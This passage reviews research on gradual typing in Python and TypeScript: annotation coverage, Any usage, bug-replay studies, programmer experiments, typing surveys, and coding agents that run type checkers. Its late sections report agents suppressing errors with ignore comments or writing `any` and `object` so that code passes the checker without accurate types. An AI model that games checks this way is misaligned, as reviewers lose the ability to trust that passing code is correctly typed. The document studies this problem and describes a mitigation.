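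Constant coverage means that developers annotated new code at about the same rate as before and left the old code alone. Libraries from before September 2015, when Python gained its type syntax, had a median coverage of 7 percent, compared with 25 percent for newer ones. This fits Instagram's experience that new code raises coverage more than old code does. It also suggests that a gradual migration tends to stop partway unless someone pushes it. Dropbox and Yelp needed weekly emails, rules and deadlines, and most open-source projects have nobody to send or enforce them.

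OpenAI's Python library had the highest coverage in Magalhães and colleagues' sample, at 61 percent. A tool generates the library from a formal description of the company's interface. Instagram also converted most of its Static Python modules by changing a code generator.

### Why programmers write Any

Nsofor and Greenman (2025), in *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type*, counted 28,478 uses of `Any` in 221 Python projects that use mypy, or about 129 per project. One researcher read more than 5,000 annotations in ten large projects, and the other sampled 92 from thirty projects. They grouped what they found into eight patterns and wrote scripts to count some of those patterns.

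| Pattern | Number found | What the checker misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary with values of type `Any` | 6,831 function signatures | Which key holds which type of value |
| Wrapper, a function that takes a function and returns a modified one | 906 functions | How the new function relates to the old one |
| Comment that suppresses an error about an overridden method | 652 comments | A subclass that may accept fewer inputs than its parent |
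| Type variable, a placeholder for a type, with no limits | 471 variables | Mismatched values that share some very broad type |

The dictionary pattern is easy to reproduce:

```python
report: dict[str, Any] = {"items": [3, 1, 2], "title": "Heights"}
find_max(report["title"])     # accepted; returns 5, the position of the t
```

The programmer knows that `items` holds a list and `title` holds text, but `dict` has only one type for all its values. Slack's engineers liked Hack's shapes because they solve this problem. Python's similar feature, `TypedDict`, requires declaring each field and doesn't suit keys computed at runtime.

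Other uses of `Any` had simple replacements. Some methods that return their own object were annotated as returning `Any`, although mypy has supported the precise type, `Self`, since version 1.0. One function that always raises an error was also annotated as returning `Any` instead of the exact type, `Never`. A coding agent that knows the type system could replace many of these, but it could do less about a wrapper whose behaviour the type system can't describe.

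Programmers using proof tools will probably leave assumptions unproved for the same two reasons. Sometimes they will lack the time or knowledge to write the proof, and better agents should help with that. In other cases the specification language won't be able to express the property, whichever agent they use. A team should record the reason for each assumption, because only those left unproved for lack of time or knowledge are worth handing back to an agent.

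`Any` makes up a small share of the annotations in most libraries. Asare and Nadi found it on a median of 2.3 percent of public parameters and 0 percent of private ones, although a few packages used it heavily. In the typical library, the four in five functions that lack full annotations leave a larger gap in checking than `Any` does.

Nsofor and Greenman examined one version of each project, so their counts don't show how long an `Any` survives. Magalhães and colleagues found that 86.6 percent of type hints never changed after being added. If `Any` behaves like other hints, most uses of it never change either. But they traced existing hints back through each project's history, so they would have missed any that had been deleted for good. The only direct figure for suppressions comes from Stripe, where engineers removed about a fifth in the first three months.

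### Declarations that turn out to be false

A wrong declaration file misleads the checker in every program that uses the library. Suppose the JavaScript version of `findMax` returns `undefined` for an empty list, and a volunteer writes this declaration:

```ts
export function findMax(items: number[]): number;
```

TypeScript now accepts `findMax([]) + 1`, which evaluates to `NaN` without raising an error. Conversely, if the declaration left out an argument that the library accepts, TypeScript would reject correct programs.

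*Checking Correctness of TypeScript Interfaces for JavaScript Libraries* (Asger Feldthaus and Anders Møller, 2014) describes a tool that finds errors in the TypeScript declaration files of JavaScript libraries. It loads a library and compares the objects created at startup with the declaration file, then analyses the code of the library's functions more lightly. Feldthaus and Møller found 142 errors in the declaration files of ten libraries.

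Jack Williams, Garrett Morris and colleagues, including Philip Wadler, applied the blame technique from gradual typing theory to the same problem. In *Mixed Messages* (2017), they wrapped JavaScript libraries in run-time checks based on their declarations and then ran the libraries' own tests. In 62 of 122 libraries, either the library or its tests broke the declaration. The wrappers changed the behaviour of 22 libraries, a problem Vitousek's team had also met in Python. Both samples are old, and volunteers have corrected many declarations since. But when the 2025 Python typing survey (Meta, 2025) asked about the hardest part of using types, problems with third-party libraries, including missing and incorrect annotations, were still among the main answers.

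A false postcondition on an unverified library can do more damage than a false type. If it contradicts another fact in a proof, the verifier will accept any conclusion in that part of the program. Williams and colleagues' test would still work for postconditions that a program can evaluate. A team could run the library's existing tests with each trusted postcondition switched on as a run-time check before any proof depends on it.

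### Replaying old bugs

To estimate how many bugs types would prevent, Gao, Bird and Barr (2017), in *To Type or Not to Type*, went back to JavaScript bugs that programmers had already fixed. They drew 400 at random from 398 projects on GitHub. For each bug they restored the code from just before the fix, added type annotations around the faulty lines, and ran Flow and TypeScript. Their example of a bug that types catch is this:

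```js
function addNumbers(x, y) { return x + y; }
console.log(addNumbers(3, "0"));     // prints 30
```

JavaScript turns 3 into text and joins it to "0". The programmer's fix replaced `"0"` with `0`, which shows that both parameters should be numbers. With `x: number, y: number`, both checkers reject the faulty call.

An annotation counted only if it would also fit the correct program. Otherwise, a researcher could "catch" any bug by writing a false annotation on the faulty line. *An Empirical Study of Type-Related Defects in Python Projects* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment for Python and used Mypy to apply the rule. With the same annotations, Mypy had to reject the faulty version and accept the fixed one.

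Flow and TypeScript each caught 60 of Gao and colleagues' 400 JavaScript bugs, or 15 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 11.5 to 18.5 percent), and the two sets overlapped almost completely. Khan and colleagues found that mypy would have caught 43 of 400 Python defects, or 11 percent. Excluding reports that were actually requests for improvements or adaptations, the share was 33 of 219, or 15 percent. A quarter of their sample came from a single project, Ansible, so the close match with the JavaScript result may be partly luck.

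TypeScript 2.0, released during Gao and colleagues' study, added an option that requires programmers to declare when a value may be missing. With it, TypeScript caught 22 bugs that version 1.8 could not, raising the share of bugs caught from 9.5 to 15 percent. Bugs involving missing values were also the largest group that mypy caught in Khan and colleagues' sample. Turning on one stricter rule can therefore catch as many bugs as annotating much more code.

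The annotations also took little work. Catching a bug in TypeScript took an average of 2.4 extra tokens, roughly a colon and a type name. Khan and colleagues needed about six annotations per bug. These figures assume that the rest of the code already had types and that the annotator knew where the bug was, so they leave out most of the work of a migration.

Gao and colleagues call 15 percent an underestimate because they could study only bugs that had survived testing and review. A checker also catches mistakes that programmers would otherwise have found themselves a few minutes later. But Gao and colleagues also assumed that the project had annotated its code comprehensively and that its programmers fixed every type error. The coverage studies show that few open-source projects come close to comprehensive annotation, and a partly annotated project gets only part of the benefit they measured.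 In a study by Xu and colleagues, cited by Nsofor and Greenman, three Python checkers caught 14 of 40 bugs in the code as it stood and 29 after the researchers added annotations.

The bugs that the checkers missed matter more for proofs. Gao and colleagues attribute 78 percent of them to errors in implementing the specification, such as a wrong condition in a branch. The next largest group was errors in text, such as a wrong web address. A formal specification could in principle rule out many of these errors. But Gao and colleagues think that public bugs often come from programmers misunderstanding what the program should do, and those programmers' specifications would probably contain the same mistake. The 78 percent is therefore closer to an upper limit on what proofs could add than to a forecast.

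### How 15 percent and 38 percent can both be true

Airbnb estimated that TypeScript would have prevented 38 percent of its incidents, two and a half times the share that Gao and colleagues found. Gao and colleagues' figure is a share of all fixed bugs in a sample of public projects, including trivial ones, whereas Airbnb's is a share of only the failures serious enough for an incident report.

With invented numbers, a single codebase can produce both figures:

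| Stage | Type errors | Other bugs | Share that types would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers write them | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| They survive tests and review | 9 | 51 | 15% |
| They cause an incident | 8 | 13 | 38% |

Tests catch most type errors because many of these errors cause a failure whenever the faulty line runs. Those that remain are usually on rarely used paths, and the page may crash when a user reaches one. Many other bugs only put the wrong label on a button and never lead to an incident. If something like this happened at Airbnb, its type checker would catch a small share of all bugs but a much larger share of those that lead to incidents.

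Half of the projects in Gao and colleagues' sample had fewer than about 1,700 lines of code, so one programmer could remember what every function expects. Airbnb had millions of lines and many teams calling one another's code. Gao and colleagues ran the checkers and published their data, whereas Airbnb's figure usually appears without a sample size or a rule for deciding which incidents counted, and the company was promoting TypeScript internally at the time. The 15 percent is therefore better evidence, but it measures something less important to a company trying to avoid outages.

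A company considering proofs could replay its own incidents in the same way, but hindsight would distort the result much more. Few type annotations fit any given line of code, so if no accurate annotation exposes a bug, types would have missed it. But a specification can state almost anything, so someone who knows that `findMax` returned the smallest item can always write a postcondition that rules it out. Nearly every incident would then count as preventable. For a fair test, someone who hasn't seen the incident report would have to write the specification from the original request.

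### Comparing JavaScript projects with TypeScript projects

Replaying a bug changes only the annotations, so it can't show whether programmers who have a checker behave differently, for instance by testing less or attempting more complicated changes. A 2022 study by Justus Bogner and Manuel Merkel, also called *To Type or Not to Type?*, instead compared finished projects, 299 in JavaScript and 305 in TypeScript.

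The TypeScript projects had fewer code smells, which are patterns that often signal poor design, than the JavaScript projects, and their code was easier to understand by a standard measure of complexity. But about 21 percent of their commits were bug fixes, compared with 13 percent in the JavaScript projects. TypeScript projects that used `any` more had slightly more code smells, but no larger share of bug fixes.

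This result doesn't show that TypeScript causes bugs. Teams choose their language, and those that choose TypeScript may be building larger or more complicated software. They may also record bugs and label the commits that fix them more carefully, so a high share of fixes could reflect good habits. The result is still awkward for anyone who expects types to visibly reduce bugs, and Instagram's engineers couldn't find a drop in their production errors either.

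Tang, Alimadadi and Sumner (2026) offer an explanation in *From Logic to Toolchains*. They classified 633 bugs from 16 active TypeScript projects, labelling some by hand and training a model to label the rest, with manual checks. The largest group, 172 bugs, came from build tools and configuration. Misuse of programming interfaces accounted for 88 bugs and type errors for 75, or 12 percent. Tang and colleagues suggest that types reduce the errors they can detect, but that most bugs in a modern web project are of other kinds.

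The 75 type errors got past a running type checker. Tang and colleagues attribute many of them to missing annotations, unsafe casts and `any`. The 75 errors should not be subtracted from Gao and colleagues' 15 percent, because some of them could not exist in JavaScript. For example, users of a TypeScript library will report a bug if it publishes the wrong type for a working function, but a JavaScript library publishes no types.

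Tang and colleagues also compare their 12 percent with about 33 percent for type-related bugs in earlier JavaScript research, and they credit gradual typing with part of the drop. They acknowledge that the comparison is indirect. The categories didn't match, so they added up every older category that might correspond, which makes 33 percent a maximum. The older research covered browser code, where most bugs involved direct changes to the page. Frameworks such as React now handle most of those changes in both typed and untyped projects.

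Each category's share also depends on how common the other kinds of bug are. Without the 172 build and configuration bugs, type errors would make up 16 percent of the sample. Two projects supplied 72 of those 172, so a different choice of projects could have given a quite different breakdown.

TypeScript is a build tool that teams have to configure, and some of the 172 bugs came from its settings, such as a configuration file that left out files the compiler needed. A verifier would add another tool with its own versions, settings and time limits. A company that counts the bugs its proofs prevent should also count the failed builds the verifier causes.

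## Experiments and surveys with programmers

Repository histories don't record how long programmers searched for the right function or whether they believed its annotation. Researchers have measured search time in experiments with set tasks, but they have had to use surveys to learn what programmers believe.

### Timing programmers with and without types

Stefan Hanenberg, a computer scientist at the University of Duisburg-Essen, has run many of the controlled experiments. In a typical one, volunteers solve small tasks in Java, which requires type annotations, and in Groovy, a dynamic language so similar that people can write it as Java without the annotations. The researchers record how long each person takes to pass all the tests.

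An early experiment found no advantage for static types. In 2010 Hanenberg asked 49 people to write a scanner, which splits program text into words and symbols, and a parser, which works out how those pieces fit together. Each person spent about 27 hours on the work. Hanenberg built a new language and editor for the comparison, according to It Will Never Work in Theory's *An Experiment About Static and Dynamic Type Systems* (2012). People without static types finished the scanner significantly faster, and there was no significant difference in how many tests the parsers passed. Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues later acknowledged in *An empirical study on the impact of static typing on software maintainability* (2013) that the reasons were unclear. One possible reason is that participants wrote their own programs from scratch, so they had little unfamiliar code that types could help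 them understand.

In later experiments, people worked with someone else's code. If a library function begins `def headline(report, finder)`, a programmer who wants to call it has to read the body to learn what `finder` must be able to do, then search the library for a class that can do it. The annotation `finder: MaxFinder` names the class, so the programmer can skip both steps. Mayer, Hanenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Static Type Systems (Sometimes) have a Positive Impact*, gave 27 people an undocumented library and five tasks. People with types were faster on three tasks and slower on the other two. Types seemed to help most when a task involved many classes or complicated types. On the simpler tasks, people with types still worked through the code systematically, which probably slowed them down.

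Hanenberg and Kleinschmager's team then tested three kinds of maintenance work on programmers who already knew Java:

| Task | Effect of static types |
|---|---|
| Using unfamiliar classes whose only documentation is their code | Faster |
| Fixing a type error | Faster |
| Fixing a semantic error, such as using an object in the wrong way | No significant difference |

People using Groovy looked at different files more often, which may explain the extra time. An earlier experiment with 31 people also found that types sped up fixing type errors but not semantic errors. Proofs are meant to prevent semantic errors, so these experiments give no direct evidence about how much proofs would help the people maintaining a program.

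### Names, checks and code completion

Types might save time because people read them, because the checker tests them, or because the editor uses them to suggest completions. A few experiments have tried to separate these effects.

Spiza and Hanenberg (2014), in *Type names without static type checking already improve the usability of APIs*, found that type names helped people use a library even without type checking, as long as the names were correct. An older experiment by Lutz Prechelt and Walter Tichy measured the effect of type checking alone. All 34 participants received code with the same documentation and type annotations, but only one of the two C compilers checked calls against the annotations. Type checking significantly reduced the time taken on one of two tasks.

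Fischer and Hanenberg (2015), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Effects of Type Systems and Code Completion*, compared TypeScript with JavaScript in Microsoft's Visual Studio, each with and without code completion. TypeScript had a large positive effect. Code completion had a marginal effect that fell just short of statistical significance.

Programmers rate editor support higher. In the 2024 Python typing survey, 59 percent of respondents called it the most useful benefit of types, against 49.8 percent for preventing bugs and 49.2 percent for documentation (Meta, 2024). Editor support includes more than completion, which may account for some of the difference. Programmers may also notice a suggestion that appears as they type more readily than a search they didn't have to make.

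One weakness of the experiments is that people usually solve tasks in both languages and learn from the first attempt. The Shape of Code (2014), a blog that reanalysed Prechelt and Tichy's data, estimated that the check saved about 10 percent of the time. The order in which people used the two compilers made a difference of about 30 percent, and the variation between individual programmers was about five times as large as the effect of the check. The blog also reanalysed the Java and Groovy experiments and again found that order and individual skill mattered more than the language. Luu, in *Literature review on the benefits of static types*, judged that only three of the controlled experiments reviewed showed an effect large enough to matter in practice. Some experiments found no effect. Faldborg and Nielsen (2015), in *Type Systems And Programmers*, compared typed and untyped versions of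 a library in Dart, a language with optional types, and got an inconclusive result.

Together, the experiments support a fairly narrow claim, that types help people find their way around unfamiliar code and fix type errors. None of the experiments followed a team through a migration, so they can't show how a partly annotated codebase affects the people working in it.

### What programmers expect at a boundary

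Researchers had long defended their designs for mixing typed and untyped code as natural or intuitive to programmers, without asking any. Tunnell Wilson, Greenman and colleagues (2018), in *The Behavior of Gradual Types*, did ask. They showed people eight programs of three to six lines and, for each one, the results under full checks, shallow checks and erasure. One of the programs, translated into Python, is:

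```python
items: Any = ["A", 3]
numbers: list[int] = items
first: int = numbers[0]
```

With full checks, the program halts on the second line because the list contains text. With shallow checks, it halts on the third line, when it reads "A". With erasure, it finishes, and `first` holds "A". People said whether they liked each result and whether they expected it.

The respondents were 34 software engineers at a large Silicon Valley company, 17 computer science students, and 90 workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Most of the engineers and most of the students disliked the erased result of this program and did not expect it. The pattern held across the programs:

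| Group | Disliked erasure in at least six of eight programs | Liked it in at least six |
|---|---|---|
| 34 engineers | 33 | 1 |
| 17 students | 16 | 0 |
| 90 Mechanical Turk workers | 43 | 30 |

In response to another question, 15 of the engineers agreed that type annotations should not change a program's behaviour, yet 14 of those 15 consistently disliked erasure, the only one of the three designs that literally satisfies this statement. Several explained that they meant the behaviour of *correct* programs, which is close to the gradual guarantee.

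Many engineers wanted more than any of the three designs offered. Another of the programs amounts to this:

```python
words: list[str] = ["hi", "bye"]
loose: Any = words
numbers: list[int] = loose
numbers[0] = 42
```

Twenty-five of the 34 engineers expected an error on the third line, where a list of text becomes a list of numbers through `Any`. Under the study's version of full checks, the error came only on the fourth line, when the program tried to write 42 into the list. Twenty-four engineers disliked all the results offered.

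Python with mypy, TypeScript and Flow all use erasure, so the most popular gradual languages behave in the way these respondents disliked most. Respondents who had already used a gradually typed language did not have significantly different expectations from those who hadn't, but with so few engineers and students, only a large difference would have been detectable.

The study doesn't prove that programmers would choose enforcement for their own work. Tunnell Wilson and colleagues did not tell respondents that full checks can slow a program down, and said they were designing a new language, which may have encouraged strong opinions. The engineers and students came from highly selective institutions. Some respondents seem to have read the run-time errors as warnings from a checker, even though they were told in the instructions that every program had passed one.

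A reader who expects Python to enforce `list[int]` will probably expect `requires a.Length > 0` to stop every call with an empty array, including calls from unverified code. A team that does not check calls from unverified code should tell readers which callers the proof covers.

### Who answers a survey about types

Since 2024, Meta and other makers of Python tools, including JetBrains and Microsoft, have run a yearly survey on typing. In 2024, 88 percent of 1,083 respondents said they used type hints "always" or "often". In 2025, the figure was 86 percent of 1,241 respondents, according to Meta's *Python Typing Survey 2025* (2025). Both figures are almost certainly too high for Python programmers in general, because people who like types are more likely to answer a survey about them.

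The early results show the bias. *2024 Python Typing Survey Analysis* (2024), a forum post written when 730 people had answered, reported that 91 percent regularly used type hints. The final figure was 88 percent, so only about four in five of the later respondents can have been regular users. A reader of the post pointed out that people who dislike typing would have muted the forum's typing category. For comparison, JetBrains' *The State of Django 2026* (2026), a survey of users of the web framework Django, found that 57 percent used type hints and another 26 percent planned to.

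Some regular users of types had little choice. Nine of the first 730 respondents in 2024 wrote that they loved "nothing" about Python's type system, and five of those nine always used it. Another forum reader asked the organisers to separate people who want types from people whose employers require them. The 2025 survey listed both reasons among its options. One respondent with over ten years of Python experience never used types by choice, but worked on a project that enforced them and complained that the resulting code no longer looked like Python.

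The reasons for not using types were mostly undramatic. In 2024 the most common was that the respondent's projects didn't require them, which 11 percent of all respondents chose, followed by lack of familiarity at 8 percent. In 2025, 819 people described the hardest part of using types. PyCon US's *Typing Summit* (2026) sorted their answers, some of which fell into more than one group:

| Hardest part | Share of answers |
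|---|---|
| Complexity and learning curve | 19.0% |
| Advanced features | 17.0% |
| Inconsistent tools and checkers | 15.1% |
| Libraries without types | 15.0% |
| Dynamic code that is hard to type | 14.8% |
| Other problems | 39.4% |

The difficulties programmers report with types vary with how often they use them. *Python Typing Survey 2026* (Wiltz, 2026), which drew 1,794 responses, found that 41.6 percent of people who used types rarely or sometimes considered the type system too complex or verbose, compared with 14.5 percent of regular users. Missing library types were a problem for 70.0 percent of regular users and 36.2 percent of occasional users. The lower rate of complaints about complexity among regular users doesn't show that practice solves the problem, since some people who find types too complex presumably stop using them. Teams adopting proofs may also struggle first with the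 language and later with the lack of specifications for libraries. Agents could remove much of the first obstacle, but the second would remain until someone wrote and tested those specifications.

### Checking in the editor or on every change

A type checker can run in the editor, where its errors are advice, or in continuous integration, the automatic tests that run on every proposed change and can block it. In 2024, 29.6 percent of respondents used types regularly but did no type checking in continuous integration. If 88 percent of respondents used types regularly, that is about a third of regular users.

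The raw answers in Meta's *Python Type System and Tooling Survey 2025 Data* (2025) suggest that programmers who use types consistently are more likely to work on projects that enforce them. Among the first 34 people to answer, 12 of the 14 who always used types had at least one project with type checking in continuous integration, compared with only 4 of the 12 who often used them. The sample is tiny and was collected within an hour. It also can't show whether the habit or the enforcement came first, since a project that blocks unannotated code makes people always annotate.

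Errors in the editor may be enough for a programmer working alone, but they are a weak guarantee for a team, because a colleague can ignore them or use different editor settings. A proof checked only in one engineer's editor would have the same weakness.

### False alarms and slow runs

Programmers who trust a checker act on its errors and stop looking for the mistakes it covers. Company accounts and survey comments describe how people lose that trust, but researchers have measured only parts of the process.

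False alarms are the most obvious cause. Mark Daly and colleagues watched four programmers use DRuby, a version of Ruby with a static type system, on two simple tasks. The researchers classified each error message by hand and judged only 13.4 percent informative. Four people are too few to generalise from, and Daly's team did not measure whether the programmers began to ignore the messages. Practitioners do report that false alarms make people resent a checker, as when users of Facebook's Pyre complained about its strict rules.

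Hanenberg and Stuchlik measured a related burden, the casts a programmer must add when a checker can't verify a correct program. In their 2011 experiment with 27 people, casts slowed down trivial tasks but made no significant difference on longer ones. A checker can therefore be irritating in daily use, where small edits are common, and still add little time to substantial work.

Slow checkers were a frequent complaint in 2024, when 22 people mentioned them unprompted. One called mypy "the only pre-commit hook I cannot use", because it often took more than 30 seconds. A pre-commit hook is a script that runs before each commit, so a slow one interrupts the programmer several times a day. People who turn it off see type errors only later, after they have moved on. Nobody has measured how long programmers will wait before they stop running a checker.

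Slow type checking has since become much less of a problem. InfoQ's *Google Adopts Pyrefly for Faster, More Accurate Python Type Checking* (2026) reports that Google replaced its own checker, Pytype, with Meta's Pyrefly, partly for speed. Marsh, whose company makes another fast checker, ty, announced in *ty 1.0* (December 1, 2026) that OpenAI had made ty its default and that checks there ran a median of 24 times faster. A slow verifier matters less when an agent does the waiting, though a company still pays for the agent's time and computing.

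### Errors in code one did not write

Missing type information in libraries has become the most common difficulty in the survey. In 2026, 65.1 percent of the 1,486 people who answered the question named it, and 44.6 percent said the type system couldn't describe everything their code does. Respondents repeatedly named Django and SQLAlchemy, the database library for which Dropbox had to write its own plugin. At least eight wrote that a library's annotations were inaccurate, incomplete or too broad.

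Such gaps make the checker report an error in the programmer's own file when the fault is in a library or another team's module. The programmer can't fix the cause, so the quickest way to finish is often to add a suppression comment. Engineers at Dropbox and Instagram describe the same problem within their own companies, where annotating a central module produced errors in files nobody had changed. The surveys measure how common the complaint is. Practitioners' accounts make it plausible that the problem teaches people to dismiss errors, but no experiment has tested this.

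The growing number of checkers adds to the problem. Gorelli (2026), in *Are you really expected to run five type-checkers now?*, names mypy, Pyrefly, Pyright, ty and Zuban, and asks how library maintainers can cope. An annotation that satisfies one checker may cause an error in another, and a user who did nothing wrong then sees that error. Half of the 2026 respondents who listed their checkers used more than one.

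Even if two proof tools are both sound, one could find a proof that the other misses. A library author who verifies code with one version of Dafny can't be sure that a user's version will find the same proof.

### Annotations that nothing enforces

False alarms make people trust a checker too little. But most engineers and students in the user study did not expect a program to ignore its annotations, so erasure can lead people to trust annotations too much.

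*Typed and Confused* starts from the hypothesis that type hints mislead developers into thinking the language enforces them, and examines the security problems that can follow. For example, a web server might use this function to keep visitors inside one folder:

```ts
function readPublic(name: string) {
  if (name.includes("..")) throw new Error("forbidden");
  return readFile("public/" + name);
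}
```

The test is meant to block requests for `../secrets`. But some web frameworks turn the request `?name[]=../secrets` into a list with one item, and TypeScript accepts the call if the framework's data has the type `any`. On a list, `includes` looks for an item exactly equal to `..` and finds none. JavaScript then converts the list to text when it builds the path, so the server reads `public/../secrets`. Checking at run time that `name` is text would have prevented this, but the annotation makes that check look unnecessary.

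In 2025, survey respondents also wrote that the lack of enforcement made it harder to trust type hints fully and to convince colleagues to use types. Many asked for optional run-time checks. In the raw answers, though, several regular users gave run-time guarantees the lowest possible score for usefulness. People who want types mainly to navigate code lose little from erasure, provided the annotations are correct.

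Nobody has measured how often trusting an unenforced type annotation causes a bug. The studies show that people expect annotations to be enforced, and practitioners describe bugs that follow when enforcement is missing, such as the false annotations that Static Python exposed at Instagram.

### When an agent runs the checker

Programmers have quickly started using AI tools with their type checkers. In 2026, 24.4 percent of 1,517 respondents said that an AI coding tool ran their checker. Of those 370, 61.6 percent also used AI to fix the errors the checker found, compared with 19.3 percent of the other respondents. The share of respondents who used types to make AI-generated code more accurate rose from 18.5 percent in 2025 to 38.4 percent in 2026.

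When asked how useful types are for AI-assisted coding, 29.8 percent of respondents said they didn't know, nearly four times the share who were unsure about any other benefit.

Some respondents already had reason for distrust. One complained of "lazy coding agents" that spread `# type: ignore` comments everywhere, and another had to repair annotations because the AI used `object` for everything. A suppression comment hides an error that the checker found, whereas an `object` annotation on the parameter of `find_max` would let a caller pass 1234 without triggering an error. In both cases the code passes the checker, and someone who sees only that result can't tell whether the types are accurate. Wiltz doesn't count either habit, so these complaints show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

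## Measurements of coding agents using type checkers

Many people in the software industry think AI has made type checking more valuable, because a checker can catch mistakes in code that nobody on the team wrote. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025) supports this view with an academic study in which 94 percent of the compilation errors in model-written code were type errors. GitHub invites readers to imagine how much their projects would improve if 94 percent of their failures went away. TypeScript became the most used language on GitHub in August 2025, and GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) linked its rise to developers wanting more reliable results from coding agents. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), an academic paper, cites GitHub's account of the 94 percent result to argue that compilers can act as a safety filter for AI-written code.

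### What the 94 percent measures

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on short TypeScript exercises, in which they wrote a function from a description, translated one from Python, or repaired one that didn't compile. On average, 94 percent of the compilation errors were type errors, and the other 6 percent were syntax errors, such as a missing bracket.

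A compiler has few other reasons to reject a TypeScript program, so the figure mostly means that models rarely get the syntax wrong. It doesn't show how often programs fail to compile, or how many compile but give the wrong answer. Qwen2.5 32B, the model that solved the most exercises, made 636 attempts at writing functions from one of the two exercise sets. About 130 failed, only 17 of them because they didn't compile. Even for the weakest model, Gemma 2 2B, compilation errors caused less than a quarter of the failures. GitHub's post presents a share of compilation errors as a share of all failures.

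Mündler and colleagues also measured what happens when most of the compilation errors go away, because they had built a method for preventing them.

### Type-constrained decoding

A language model writes code one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or a symbol. At each step the model gives every possible token a probability, and the software running the model picks one at random using these probabilities. Type-constrained decoding checks the token before adding it to the program. If the code so far plus the new token could still be completed into a program that type-checks, the software keeps the token. If not, it sets the token's probability to zero and picks again.

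An ordinary type checker can't perform this test, because it judges finished programs. Suppose a model has written this much:

```ts
function tallest(names: string[], heights: number[]): string {
  const best = findMax(heights);
  return best
```

`best` is a number, but the function has to return text. The test would treat three possible continuations like this:

| Next piece of code | Result | Reason |
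|---|---|---|
| `;` | Rejected | The function would return a number |
| `.length` | Rejected | Numbers have no length |
| `.toString` | Accepted | Calling it produces text |

To accept the third, the software has to look ahead. It starts from the current type, a number, and searches the operations the language allows on that type until it finds a sequence that produces text.

With this method, the models made less than half as many compilation errors when writing and translating functions. The share of correct programs rose much less, by a relative 3.5 percent for functions written from scratch. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, went from 79.6 to 81.8 percent on the exercises above. The relative gain was 37 percent when the models repaired programs that hadn't compiled. Writing a program took 39 percent longer on one set of exercises and 52 percent longer on the other.

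The example also shows why fewer type errors needn't mean many more correct programs. `tallest` should return `names[best]`, the name of the tallest person. A model that adds `.toString()` instead passes the type check but returns "2". Steering often led to a correct program. Of the 21 programs that compiled only when Qwen2.5 32B was steered, 15 also passed their tests. Sometimes it failed, as when CodeLlama 34B, steered away from a method that didn't exist, chose `.toString` and then kept chaining calls without finishing the line.

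These results come from small models on small exercises, and Mündler and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer type errors on such exercises. They also cite tests on difficult Rust problems, where 18 to 39 percent of the programs written by leading models of the time failed to compile. The method would be harder to apply to proofs, because there is no quick general test for whether a half-written proof can still be finished.

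### Any in agents' pull requests

A model can also get past a type checker by writing `any`. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) measured how often agents do this in real TypeScript projects. It used a public collection of pull requests, which are proposed changes that maintainers accept or reject, described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). The collection covers five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) and ends in August 2025, so the agents in it are now more than a year old.

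Lee and colleagues searched the pull requests for text patterns that suggest a change to TypeScript types. They then had one copy of an OpenAI model classify each candidate and a second copy review the decision, which left 545 pull requests by agents and 269 by people.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of `any` added per pull request (mean) | 2.16 | 0.24 |
| Different advanced type features per pull request (mean) | 5.50 to 6.74, depending on the agent | 2.66 |
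| Accepted | 45.8% | 25.3% |
| Rejected | 42.6% | 2.6% |

The advanced features include two more escape hatches. One is TypeScript's cast, and the other is an exclamation mark after a value, which tells the checker that the value isn't missing. Agents used both more often than people did.

The ninefold difference in `any` use is probably an overestimate, because Lee and colleagues counted uses per pull request, not per line, and larger changes have more room for `any`. Agents also used more of the careful type features, as expected if their changes were larger. A few pull requests may account for much of the average. The reported effect size of 0.32 standard deviations implies a standard deviation of about six uses around an average of two, so a small number of pull requests must have added `any` many times.

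Agents and people also did different kinds of work. In an earlier version of the collection, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that half of Claude Code's pull requests added features, compared with 29 percent of people's, and new features need new annotations. Copilot's most common task was fixing bugs, at 42 percent of its pull requests, and in Lee and colleagues' sample it removed more uses of `any` than it added. Projects differ as well, since some forbid `any` and others allow it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) accounts for this by sampling equal numbers of agents' and people's pull requests from the same project in the same three months, 2,275 of each. Lee and colleagues didn't match their two groups this way. Agents quite possibly do write `any` more often than people for the same task, but Lee and colleagues'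 study can't show how much more often.

Lee and colleagues were surprised that agents' pull requests were 1.8 times as likely to be accepted despite these habits, and suggest that projects may be accumulating hidden problems. The gap probably arose because far more of the human pull requests were undecided. About 72 percent of them had been neither accepted nor rejected, presumably because they were still open when the data was collected, compared with 12 percent of the agents'. Among decided pull requests, maintainers accepted about 91 percent of people's and 52 percent of agents'.

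People's code is also accepted more often in other comparisons. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* reports acceptance rates of 76.8 percent for people and between 38 and 65 percent for the five agents, and *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports 91.0 percent for people and 83.8 percent for agents. So there's little reason to think that maintainers are easier on agents' code.

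### AgenticTyper

An agent that may suppress errors is less of a problem if it has to say why. Pohle (2026), in *AgenticTyper*, built a system on this principle for adding type checking to old JavaScript projects. Pohle planned three phases and has so far built and tested the first:

| Phase | What TypeScript checks | What guards against changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| One | The minimum, with types written in comments | A comparison of compiled output |
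| Two | Also reports values that have silently become `any` | The same comparison |
| Three | Strict rules, such as tests for missing values | Regression tests or manual checks |

TypeScript erases types when it compiles, so an edit that only adds types leaves the compiled JavaScript unchanged. After each edit, a script compiles the file, compares the output with the original's, and alerts the agent to any difference. This check doesn't need tests, which matters because old projects often have few. The third phase can't use it because satisfying the strict rules often means changing the code that runs.

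When an agent can't remove an error without changing behaviour, it writes a suppression comment and explains it. If the error is a real bug, the comment marks it for a person, along these lines:

```js
/** @param {number[]} items */
function label(items) {
  // @ts-expect-error BUG: findMax returns a number, which has no toUpperCase
  return findMax(items).toUpperCase();
}
```

If the code works but TypeScript can't describe it, the comment gives a neutral explanation instead. A reviewer can then search for the bugs and skip the rest.

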